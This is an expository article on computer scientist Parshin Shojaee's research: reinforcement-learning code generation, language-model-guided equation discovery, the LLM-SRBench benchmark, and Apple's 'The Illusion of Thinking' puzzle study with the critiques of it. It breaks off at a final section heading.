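# Parshin Shojaee's career and research on language models

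## Who is Parshin Shojaee, and how did her career develop?

Parshin Shojaee is a computer scientist who studies how well large language models reason and how scientists might use them to discover formulas. She received her PhD from Virginia Tech in 2026 under computer science professor Chandan K. Reddy. Outside her field, she is known mostly for *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper she co-wrote as an intern at Apple. She and her colleagues reported that the reasoning models of the time failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Most of her doctoral work aimed to get language models to write programs and equations that a computer can check.

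### The ideas her work builds on

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "Water at sea level boils at 100 degrees", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Celsius". The model adds a token to the text, then predicts the next one from the longer text, and repeats this until it has a paragraph. Its training text includes code and mathematics, so it can produce code and formulas the same way.

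A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, an ordinary model may answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and their sum is 408, and it may check the result another way before answering. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the "thinking" mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and her Apple co-authors call them large reasoning models, or LRMs.

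Developers get much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well without showing the model the correct output. For example, if the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a test program can run each attempt on ten lists and award 1 if all ten come out sorted and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful kinds of attempt more probable. This method needs a reliable way of scoring, and code is convenient because a computer can run it. Shojaee's 2023 paper on code generation uses this approach.

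Symbolic regression, also called equation discovery, is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Ordinary regression starts from a form that the analyst has chosen, such as a straight line, and adjusts the constants. Symbolic regression has to find the form as well. Take a stone that falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 metres in two and 44.1 metres in three. The program should arrive at *d* = 4.9*t*², having worked out both that time enters as a square and that the constant is 4.9. A common way of scoring a candidate formula *f* on *n* measurements is the mean squared error,

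(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)²,

where *xᵢ* is the input, *yᵢ* is the measured result, and a lower number is better.

There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidates, varies and combines the better ones, scores the results and repeats. For the falling stone, a pool might hold 10*t*, 4*t*² and *t*³, with mean squared errors of about 75, 26 and 147. The search drops *t*³ and changes the others. One change to 4*t*² gives 5*t*², which has an error of 0.33, and the next round starts from there. Classical programs make these changes more or less at random. In her 2026 dissertation, *Steps Toward Open-ended Reasoning and Discovery with Language Models*, Shojaee uses a language model to guide them, expecting a model trained on scientific text to guess better than chance.

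But that same training makes the method hard to test. The law of falling bodies is in physics textbooks, so a language model can produce 4.9*t*² from memory and ignore the measurements. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score by recall. It is hard to establish from outside. Shojaee and colleagues encountered this difficulty with the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Human contestants did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 papers, while the models did worse. The Apple team suggests that the models may have been trained on the older questions, and gives this uncertainty as a reason for testing on puzzles instead.

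A formula can also closely fit the known measurements and still be wrong. The straight line *d* = 19.6*t* − 16.3 comes within about three metres of each of the stone's three positions. At ten seconds it predicts about 180 metres, but the true law (ignoring air resistance) gives 490. Testing at ten seconds uses out-of-distribution data, which is data outside the range or kind used for fitting or training. Such a test can distinguish a formula that captures the law from one that only passes near the known points.

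### From operations research to language models

Shojaee earned her bachelor's degree at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, then moved to Virginia Tech for a master's degree in operations research and stayed for a doctorate in computer science. A June 2026 copy of her website lists the degrees in this order but gives no years for the first two.

Parshin Shojaee's earliest papers come from operations research, the mathematics of using limited resources well, such as deciding where to build fire stations or which job to run first on a machine. The csauthors database lists at least 17 papers under her name from 2020 to 2026. The first is about placing facilities to cover as much demand as possible when demand is spread continuously over an area and a facility may cover part of a zone. A 2021 paper applies neural networks to streams of sensor readings from factories. Three more followed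 in 2022. Two of them deal with data in connected factories, one with choosing which data to gather and the other with sharing data without revealing private information. The third, with Xiaoyu Chen and Ran Jin, treats organ matching as a recommendation problem, in which an algorithm produces a short ranked list, as an online shop does with products.

None of these five papers has a language model in its title. Her focus changed in 2023, when she published on code generation with Reddy, Aneesh Jain and Sindhu Tipirneni. She was therefore working with Reddy by then, though the exact start of her doctorate is undocumented. Her earlier and later work are connected. One of the 2022 factory papers uses a contextual bandit, a simple relative of reinforcement learning that chooses among options and learns from the reward each choice brings. In 2026 she co-authored a paper in *Computers & Operations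 Research* on using language models to discover rules of thumb for scheduling jobs on a single machine, a standard operations research problem.

Equation discovery became the main subject of her doctorate. Between 2023 and 2025, she wrote four papers on it with Reddy and two Carnegie Mellon University researchers, Kazem Meidani and Amir Barati Farimani. The first two list Shojaee and Meidani as equal contributors. Shashank Gupta of the research institute AI2 joined them for LLM-SR, a method that has a language model write equations as programs. Khoa Doan of VinUni, a university in Vietnam, and Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen joined for LLM-SRBench, a set of test problems designed to make recall less useful. She and Reddy alone wrote a survey of artificial intelligence in scientific discovery, which appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2025.

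On her website, Shojaee also lists Yuanqi Du of Cornell and Yunyao Li of Adobe among the people whose mentorship and collaboration shaped her research. Besides the equation papers, her publications cover traffic forecasting, preparing data tables for prediction, question answering across several products, and a method for reducing sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Seven of the 17 papers on her publication list date from 2025.

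### The Apple internship

The best evidence for when Shojaee interned at Apple is a round-up of students' summer placements, published on 16 July 2025 by Virginia Tech's Sanghani Center for Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics. It lists her as a research intern at Apple in Seattle, working on a project about understanding and improving reasoning in large language models (Sanghani Center, 2025). It also credits her as a contributor to *The Illusion of Thinking*, which was already out.

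She must have started before that. A footnote to her name in the paper reads "Work done during an internship at Apple", and Apple's account of a 2025 workshop on reasoning and planning attaches the same remark to her but to none of her co-authors. The paper appeared in June 2025. Some of its web sources were last accessed on 15 May, and one of the main models it tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February. So the internship had begun by June at the latest, probably by mid-May, and lasted at least until mid-July. One continuous stay is the simplest reading of these dates, though two shorter ones would also fit. The first and last days are not public.

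It is less clear who supervised her, but it was most likely Mehrdad Farajtabar, the last of the paper's six authors. In machine learning, the last author is usually the senior researcher on a project, and his profile on The Org, a directory of company staff, describes him as a research scientist and team lead at Apple since August 2022. He had hosted interns before, including Iman Mirzadeh, who interned with him at Google DeepMind in the last months of 2021, according to Mirzadeh's November 2025 CV. Mirzadeh has been a senior machine learning researcher at Apple since May 2023 and shares first authorship of *The Illusion of Thinking* with Shojaee, so he may well have worked with her day to day.

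That is still an inference from job titles and the order of names. Shojaee thanks Farajtabar, Mirzadeh and Samy Bengio, another Apple author, together, without identifying any of them as her supervisor. Mirzadeh's CV does not list interns. The remaining two authors, Keivan Alizadeh and Maxwell Horton, were also at Apple.

The internship brought her into an existing line of research. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Bengio and Farajtabar had already published GSM-Symbolic, a study of the limits of language models in mathematics, with two other colleagues. Shojaee had spent two years on ways to make models produce formulas and code, but both lines of research concerned whether a model works out an answer or recalls it. LLM-SRBench, her own attempt to separate the two in equation discovery, came out the same year.

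### Recognition, the degree and her last known affiliation

Shojaee lists as awards a Pratt Fellowship, held during her PhD, and two oral presentations at major machine learning conferences in 2025. These conferences present most accepted papers as posters and select only a few for talks. She presented LLM-SR at ICLR, where she puts the selection at the top 1.8 per cent, and LLM-SRBench at ICML, where she puts it at the top 1 per cent. Both papers came from her work on equations. *The Illusion of Thinking* also passed peer review, at NeurIPS in 2025, but she lists no oral presentation for it. She also lists coverage of her research in *Nature*, CNBC, *The Guardian* and *Forbes*, among others.

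Virginia Tech Graduate School's spring graduation programme, *Commencement* (2026), lists "Shojaee, Seyedeh Parshin" among the new doctors in Computer Science and Applications, with Reddy as chair of her committee. The university's repository dates her dissertation 16 June 2026.

Some pages about her still describe her as a student, but they are out of date and do not cast doubt on her degree. A June 2026 copy of her website calls her a final-year PhD student, and a December 2025 copy of the Sanghani Center's *Parshin Shojaee* profile lists her as a student advised by Reddy. Her last documented affiliation is Virginia Tech, through her June 2026 dissertation.

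## How did her research move from writing code to discovering equations?

A model trained to imitate text learns to produce programs and formulas that look right, but a program also has to run and a formula has to fit the data. In 2023 and 2024, Shojaee and her colleagues published four methods that address this problem by adding a score that a computer can calculate. The methods differ mainly in whether they use the score during training, to choose the next symbol, or in a search built around an already trained model.

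### PPOCoder: rewarding code that runs

PPOCoder, from January 2023, uses the score in training. In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) started with CodeT5, a small model already trained on a large body of code. They cut the last 25 tokens from Python functions and had CodeT5 fill them in. Only 52.14 per cent of the completed functions compiled.

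Their reward has four parts. The first comes from running the program. If the task has unit tests, which check a program's output against known answers, a program scores +1 for passing them all, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. If there are no tests, it scores +1 for compiling and −1 otherwise.

A single number at the end of a whole program gives the model little guidance, so two more parts compare the program with a correct reference. One measures the share of the reference's grammatical structure that reappears in the new program, and the other measures the share of its data-flow links, which record where each variable gets its value. The fourth part is a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of the original CodeT5, to preserve what the model already knew.

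Suppose a program fails one test but reproduces 60 per cent of the reference's structure and half its data-flow links. It earns −0.3 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.8 before the penalty. With the bug fixed and the similarities unchanged, it would earn 2.1. Because the terms are weighted equally, a near-copy that fails a test but matches the reference by 95 per cent on both measures earns 1.6, more than the 1.4 earned by a correct program that matches by only 20 per cent.

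After this training, 97.68 per cent of the completed functions compiled. The share that exactly matched the original code rose only from 42.61 to 42.63 per cent, so the model had not reached that compilation rate by writing trivial code. But the feedback improved syntax far more than logic. On APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests, a larger CodeT5 solved 1.30 per cent at the first attempt without PPOCoder and 1.74 per cent with it.

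### TPSR: scoring formulas during the writing

Two months later, Shojaee and Meidani made the same criticism of models that write equations. Other researchers had trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on synthetic formulas paired with data. Given a new table of numbers, such a model writes a formula one token at a time. It puts each operator before its inputs, so sin(*x*) + 2 becomes "+, sin, *x*, 2". The model is trained to match the tokens of a reference formula, but a formula with one wrong token may fit the data very badly.

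*Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2023) cites PPOCoder among the work on code that suggested a remedy. The paper's new method, TPSR, uses the score while the model generates an equation, instead of changing the model's weights as PPOCoder did.

TPSR does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method best known from game-playing programs. Each partial formula is a point on a tree, and each possible next token is a branch. The search follows branches that have scored well or had few visits, then adds one of the tokens that the transformer rates most likely. The transformer completes the formula, an optimiser fits its constants, and TPSR calculates a reward. For each earlier choice on the branch, TPSR records the best reward found below it. After a few rounds, it chooses the next token and repeats the process.

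The reward is

*r* = 1/(1 + NMSE) + *λ* exp(−*l*/*L*),

where NMSE is the mean squared error divided by the average square of the measured values, *l* is the number of tokens in the formula and *L* is the maximum the model can write. The constant *λ* sets the price of length. Suppose *L* is 200, and compare a formula of 20 tokens and an error of 0.02 with one of 100 tokens and an error of 0.001. With *λ* = 0 the long formula wins, 0.999 to 0.980. With *λ* = 0.1 the short one wins, 1.071 to 1.060.

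Shojaee and colleagues tested this on 119 equations from the Feynman lectures on physics, using an existing transformer called E2E. With ordinary sampling, E2E fitted 84.8 per cent of them almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). TPSR with *λ* = 0 raised this to 95.2 per cent, but the average formula grew from about 51 elements to 84. With *λ* = 0.1 it reached 94.9 per cent with 57 elements, keeping nearly all the gain in accuracy while avoiding most of the extra length. On a separate set of synthetic problems, the formulas written with *λ* = 0 also did worse on inputs far outside the original range, which suggests that some of the extra terms were fitting quirks of the data.

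### SNIP: one space for formulas and numbers

TPSR still searched through strings of symbols, where a small edit can change the curve greatly. For example, *x*² and *x*³ differ by one token, but as *x* becomes more negative, *x*² rises and *x*³ falls. The third method searched instead in a space where equations that are close together have similar curves.

In *SNIP*, Meidani, Shojaee and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers together, one on formulas and the other on the matching tables of numbers. Each transformer turns its input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training on about 60 million synthetic pairs moved each formula's vector closer to the vector of its own data and further from those of other data. The method comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

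For example, there might be three formulas, each with its own table. If sin(*x*) has a similarity of 2 to its own table and 0 to the other two, the training formula (with its scaling constant set to 1) gives the correct match a probability of e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. Training adjusts both transformers to bring that probability closer to 1.

SNIP used its shared representation for two tasks. One was predicting how a function behaves from its formula, such as how much of its graph curves upwards. With only 100 training examples, a network without SNIP's pretraining reached an *R*² of 0.292 on this task, while both versions with it scored above 0.745.

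They also used SNIP for equation discovery, connecting the half that reads numbers to the formula-writing half of E2E, the model TPSR had used. The search starts from vectors for samples and slightly altered copies of the data. It turns each vector into a formula, fits the constants and moves towards the vectors that score best. On the Feynman equations, the resulting formulas averaged about 32 elements, compared with 70 for Operon, a strong evolutionary program. However, SNIP could handle at most ten input variables and only the operators in its synthetic training data.

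Both TPSR and SNIP worked with unlabelled numbers. Neither could use information about what each column measured, such as temperature or the stretch of a spring, which is often the first thing a scientist would consider.

### LLM-SR: equations as Python functions

In *LLM-SR*, Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024) supplied that information in words. They used two general models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, whose training text included science and code, rather than training their own. Like TPSR and SNIP, *LLM-SR* separates a formula's form from its constants. It adapts its pool of candidates from FunSearch, an earlier system that uses a language model to evolve programs.

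Each prompt describes the problem and its variables, shows the scoring code and includes two earlier equations written as Python functions. The language model writes four new equation skeletons, which give the form of the equation but leave up to ten constants blank. An optimiser fills in the constants, and the score is the negative of the mean squared error. LLM-SR discards any function that fails to run or takes more than 30 seconds.

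The pool has ten "islands" that develop separately, so one early success can't take over the whole search. A new function joins its island if it beats the best one there. Every four hours LLM-SR clears the five worst islands and restarts each with a good function from a surviving island. To build the next prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short programs. Length matters only in this draw, whereas TPSR penalised it in the reward.

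One step is easy to follow on a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that friction gradually slows. Suppose the true acceleration is −4*x* − 0.5*v*³, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity. There are four measurements. At rest at positions 1 and 2, the weight has accelerations of −4 and −8. Passing the centre at velocities 1 and 2, it has accelerations of −0.5 and −4. The first skeleton is an ordinary spring with simple friction:

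```python
def equation(x, v, params):
    return params[0]*x + params[1]*v
```

The optimiser sets the constants to −4 and −1.7. The spring term is exactly right, but the function's predictions at the centre, −1.7 and −3.4, are off by 1.2 and 0.6. The mean squared error is (1.2² + 0.6²)/4 = 0.45, so the function enters the pool with a score of −0.45 and may appear in the next prompt.

Suppose the language model then replaces `v` with `v*abs(v)`, a common form for air resistance. The best constant is now about −0.97 and the score rises to −0.059. If a later function uses `v**3`, the optimiser finds −0.5 and the error disappears. The functions' predictions differ more outside the measured range. At the centre with a velocity of 4, the three functions predict −6.8, −15.5 and −32, and the last is correct.

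### How well LLM-SR worked

The Feynman problems, the usual test equations, were unsuitable for testing LLM-SR. It often reached a very low error on them within 20 rounds, sometimes with its first answer, which suggested that the language models had memorized the equations. Shojaee and colleagues therefore made up equations for two oscillators, with unusual combinations of terms, and for the growth of *E. coli*, with new temperature and acidity effects. Their fourth problem used real measurements of how an aluminium alloy stretches under load at six temperatures, a relationship for which no accepted formula exists.

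They compared LLM-SR with six other programs. The table shows the two strongest of the six, PySR and uDSR. Each cell gives the normalised error on familiar conditions, then on out-of-distribution data, such as an earlier period or a temperature left out of the fitting.

| Problem | PySR | uDSR | LLM-SR (Mixtral) | LLM-SR (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation 1 | 0.0009 / 0.3106 | 0.0003 / 0.0007 | 7.89×10⁻⁸ / 0.0002 | 4.65×10⁻⁷ / 0.0005 |
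| Oscillation 2 | 0.0002 / 0.0098 | 0.0032 / 0.0015 | 0.0030 / 0.0291 | 2.12×10⁻⁷ / 3.81×10⁻⁵ |
| *E. coli* growth | 0.0376 / 1.0141 | 0.3322 / 5.4584 | 0.0026 / 0.0037 | 0.0214 / 0.0264 |
| Aluminium | 0.0331 / 0.1304 | 0.0502 / 0.1761 | 0.0162 / 0.0946 | 0.0210 / 0.0516 |

LLM-SR's advantage was clearest on the bacteria problem, where its out-of-distribution errors were tiny and the other programs' were enormous. The authors write that both versions of LLM-SR consistently beat the baselines, which is slightly too strong, since the Mixtral version lost to PySR on Oscillation 2. LLM-SR ran for about 2,500 rounds and the search-based baselines for more than two million, but calling a language model takes far more computation than making a random edit to a formula.

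Tests on Oscillation 2 with GPT-3.5 showed that most of LLM-SR's precision came from the optimiser and the repeated search. The full method had an in-distribution error of 2.12×10⁻⁷. The error rose to 0.378 when the language model had to write the constants itself, and to 0.101 without the repeated search. Other changes to the method raised it much less: to 4.65×10⁻⁵ without the description of the problem, 3.22×10⁻⁵ with one-line expressions in place of programs, and 6.23×10⁻⁶ with a single island. Scientific knowledge clearly helped, but on this problem LLM-SR beat PySR even without the description.

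A very low error also did not mean that LLM-SR had found the law. The true equation for Oscillation 2 was

d*v*/d*t* = 0.3 sin(*t*) − 0.5*v*³ − *xv* − 5*x* exp(0.5*x*).

LLM-SR recovered the first three terms, including their constants, but replaced the fourth with 5(1 − exp(*x*)). At *x* = 0.5, the original term gives −3.21 and the replacement gives −3.24. At *x* = 4, they give about −148 and −268. The oscillator stays roughly between −2 and 2, so even the out-of-distribution test, which changed the time period, could not reveal much of the difference.

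### What later researchers kept and replaced

By 2026 LLM-SR had become a standard baseline, and its scores were well behind the best, but some newer methods still used its basic format. In *EvoMO-SR*, Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues (2026) have a language model write Python skeletons and an optimiser fit the constants. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of template.

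Rossetti and colleagues also ran LLM-SR 20 times on each of the original oscillators with a small Llama model. On Oscillation 2, the median error was a low 2.85×10⁻⁵, but 60 per cent of the equations shared no additive term with the true one. The near miss in the original paper therefore looks fairly typical, or even lucky. Their own method keeps formulas short by selecting for both accuracy and size. It had lower median errors than LLM-SR on both oscillators, but the differences were not statistically significant.

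A more basic objection is that the evolutionary loop may add little. In *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, Li (2026) gave a language model 100 calls per problem. The median out-of-distribution error was 0.045 when the model saw its best earlier equations and 0.049 when it was asked afresh each time, which is practically the same. Shojaee and her colleagues, however, saw a large loss in performance when they removed the loop. LLM-SR's original runs were far longer, and a long search may gain something that 100 calls cannot show. But Li gave both methods the same number of calls, which is the right way to tell whether feedback or more attempts makes the difference.

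Li's alternative, PTB-Search, collects terms from 100 independent proposals and looks for the best-fitting combination of at most six. On LLM-SRBench, the later test set by Shojaee and colleagues, PTB-Search produced numerically accurate equations for 73.2 per cent of problems, using a tenth of the standard number of calls. The published figure for LLM-SR with the same small model was 49.2 per cent.

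Other researchers gave the language model more to do before it submits an equation. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) used an agent that can first write and run its own analyses of the data. They tried it on 12 problems, including one about a population whose growth rises and falls at a fixed frequency. The standard optimiser kept settling on the wrong frequency, but the agent scanned possible frequencies itself, found the right one and wrote it into the equation.

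AgenticEvolve met the accuracy target on all 12 problems for $6.54 in total, while LLM-SR met it on three for $111.34. The comparison is based on one run per problem. Much of the cost gap arises because LLM-SR, an older design, uses thousands of separate answers, and Peng and colleagues ran it with a newer kind of model that wrote out long reasoning for each one.

Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, object that the single error score given to a language model does not show whether an equation's form is wrong or only its constants. They returned to training the model, rewarding valid syntax, consistent physical units, similarity to the true formula and numerical fit. This reward resembles PPOCoder's, but for equations instead of code. Their model recovered the exact form of 57.98 per cent of the Feynman equations, though some of that success may come from memorisation.

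## What did her tests of language models find, and do the findings hold?

Shojaee published two tests of language models in 2025, one on discovering equations and one on solving puzzles. Both try to avoid problems that a model could answer from memory. LLM-SRBench alters known scientific equations, and *The Illusion of Thinking* makes familiar puzzles larger. By the strictest measure in LLM-SRBench, equation discovery is still very hard for language models. The puzzle findings hold up less well, because newer models can solve much larger puzzles and some of the original failures had causes other than poor reasoning.

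### Equations that are not in the textbooks

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, went well beyond the few made-up equations used to test LLM-SR, with 239 problems of two kinds.

The first 111 problems rearrange equations from the Feynman lectures. For each equation, the team picked one input as the new unknown and had algebra software solve for it. For example, the mass of a moving body is *m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *m*₀ is its mass at rest, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. Solving for speed gives *v* = *c*√(1 − *m*₀²/*m*²), the same law in a less familiar form. The team dropped any rearranged equation that a model could write down without seeing the data.

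The other 128 problems mix real scientific terms with invented ones. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate both kinds. In a chemical reaction, for example, the rate of change of a concentration *A* often includes the term −*kA*. An invented term might be *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴). With both constants set to 1, this term is about 0.01 at a concentration of 0.1, rises to 0.5 at a concentration of 1 and falls back to about 0.01 at 10. This term isn't in textbooks, so a program can find it only from the data. The team checked that each equation had a numerical solution, used GPT-4o to assess whether it was new, and had two experts review it.

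They tried LLM-SR and two other discovery methods, LaSR and SGA, with three language models that were already fairly weak for 2025: Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Each method could call its model 1,000 times per problem. The main score was symbolic accuracy, the share of answers with the right form, ignoring the values of the constants. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched those of two authors on 94.6 per cent of 130 sampled answers.

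The table shows the results for LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini. A "close fit" means that every test prediction was within 10 per cent of the true value.

| Problems | Number | Right form | Close fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | 111 | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| Invented terms: chemistry | 36 | 11.1% | 52.8% |
| Invented terms: biology | 24 | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| Invented terms: physics | 43 | 9.9% | 36.4% |
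| Invented terms: materials science | 25 | 20.2% | 88.3% |

The 31.5 per cent was the best score on the rearranged equations. The paper gives 28.1 per cent as the best for invented terms, but that is LaSR's score in materials science alone. Across all 128 problems with invented terms, the best combination was LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini, at about 13.5 per cent. Recall was little help, since without the data no model found the right form for more than 7.2 per cent of the rearranged equations or 4.5 per cent of the invented-term problems in any one field.

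The gap between the last two columns matters more than the low scores. In materials science, LLM-SR nearly always predicted the measurements well but usually found the wrong equation. Methods with higher symbolic accuracy also tended to do better on out-of-distribution data, so finding the right equation has practical value.

### Scores on LLM-SRBench in 2026

Symbolic accuracy was still low in October 2026. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports 12.66 per cent on the invented-term problems for its own method, HarnessSR, which optimises the program around the language model. LLM-SR scored between 4.65 and 5.43 per cent in the same tests, even with newer models. The 2026 tests used a different marker and different settings from those in 2025, so these scores don't mean that LLM-SR got worse. HarnessSR's lead over LLM-SR under the same conditions is better evidence of progress than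 a comparison with the 2025 scores.

The choice of marker is a problem. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found single-digit symbolic accuracy for all the methods it compared when GPT-5 did the marking. The researchers also read the marking logs and found that the marker sometimes altered the constants in the true equation, so they added a correction.

The test of numerical accuracy has become much stricter. The original paper allowed errors of up to 10 per cent, while *Coupled Harness--Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) uses limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent on the invented-term problems.

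Many newer papers leave out the rearranged equations. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) explains that models may still find these easier to recall from training. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) found that a fixed library of formulas, with no information about what the variables meant, could reach a large fraction of the invented-term problems. The language model added a steady benefit mainly when the library had a real gap. So the invented terms may prevent recall without requiring much scientific knowledge, and a high score alone would not show that a model had used any.

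### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee's Apple paper used controlled problems to test reasoning models. Its best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The same simple method works for any number of discs. To move *n* discs, a solver moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer.

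The other puzzles were Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers swap places; River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat under rules about who may be together; and Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens.

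On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds failed almost completely on large ones. Claude with thinking solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi nearly every time, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more discs.

Two other results surprised the team. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer reasoning at first, but near the point of failure they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. This decline was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi.

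### Did the models run out of space?

The best-known reply came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test had measured how much a model could write. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the reply's text. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Some of the reply's points were still correct.

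Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens. Thirteen discs need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens, so a model could not have listed a full solution within the 64,000-token limit. But the models were already failing at eight discs, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. The abstract of the first version, listed as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, said that the puzzles "systematically exceed" the limits at the reported failure points. The revised version says only that they "risk exceeding" them, and also states that most models failed well before the limit.

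Shojaee and colleagues removed the results above 12 discs. They also pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten discs. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest towers but not the collapse.

A related objection is that small errors add up, so accuracy on the whole puzzle can collapse even if the model stays just as reliable on each move. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 77 per cent chance of a perfect answer with eight discs, 36 per cent with ten and under 2 per cent with twelve. The Apple team replied by testing DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of tokens. The model failed at eight discs, whereas with the randomness it had solved 18.2 per cent of eight-disc puzzles and failed at nine.

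This reply only partly answers the objection, since a model can make mistakes without any randomness. The scores are better evidence. If Claude solved 95 per cent of the five-disc puzzles, the same error rate per move would let it solve about 66 per cent with eight discs. It solved almost none, so something besides the number of moves must have changed as the puzzles grew.

The models may have failed partly because they stopped before completing a solution. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 discs, all small enough to fit within the models' limits. They counted wrong solutions separately from cases where the model stopped and wrote that the task was too long. Those cases made up 73.4 per cent of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, the two main reasoning models in the Apple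 paper.

Giving up would also help explain why the reasoning became shorter near the point of failure. It probably can't explain every failure in Apple's results, because the Apple team kept only answers in the requested format and often found an illegal move early in the list. Still, Igbinedion and colleagues more than halved the problem by training a model on examples of reasoning that did not give up, so giving up looks more like a habit from training than a fixed limit on reasoning.

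### Impossible puzzles and short programs

Lawsen was clearly right about River Crossing. The original test gave models a score of zero on puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, even though these puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. In their reply, they call the larger ones "less suitable" for testing planning, which understates the mistake. But most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves, so the main result for River Crossing still holds.

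Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, instead of the solution itself. Several did very well and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may only require recall.

Both points are reasonable and compatible. The models knew the method for the Tower of Hanoi but could not reliably carry it out over hundreds of moves. Supplying the method brought no real improvement, which supports this explanation. In response to critics, the team repeated that test with Checker Jumping and got the same result. This second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the supplied method was a trial-and-error search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

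Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave newer models the best strategy for both puzzles and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position in each call. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini made few errors at any step, up to 12 discs. On Checker Jumping, models repeatedly made the same mistake at a few positions. Looking several moves ahead and taking votes among the answers fixed most of these mistakes. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. In the Apple paper, models were already failing with four on each side, which takes 24 moves.

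An outside program kept track of the position and counted the votes, so this was not a test of one model writing one long answer. But it does show that the models could follow the rules and make nearly all the individual moves, but had trouble putting hundreds of them together without a mistake.

### How the paper and its reception changed

The NeurIPS version keeps the three ranges, the collapse and the fall in reasoning length. Besides the changes to the puzzles and the new tests, it adds another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and an appendix of replies to critics. The abstract is slightly milder. Apple's page for the paper ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and the NeurIPS version drops "crucial" and "true".

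That wording had shaped much of the argument. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus read the results as support for his long-standing view that neural networks work within the range of their training data and break down outside it. He accepted that many people also fail with eight discs, but argued that a useful machine should be more reliable than a person.

Others thought the paper claimed too much. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed its abstract for news reports that reasoning models only match patterns. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* argued that the team had passed over simple explanations in favour of a broad claim about reasoning. Later evidence mostly supports this criticism. The puzzles did reveal a weakness in carrying out long procedures, but a model with that weakness can still reason well about other problems.

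### Do the findings describe newer models?

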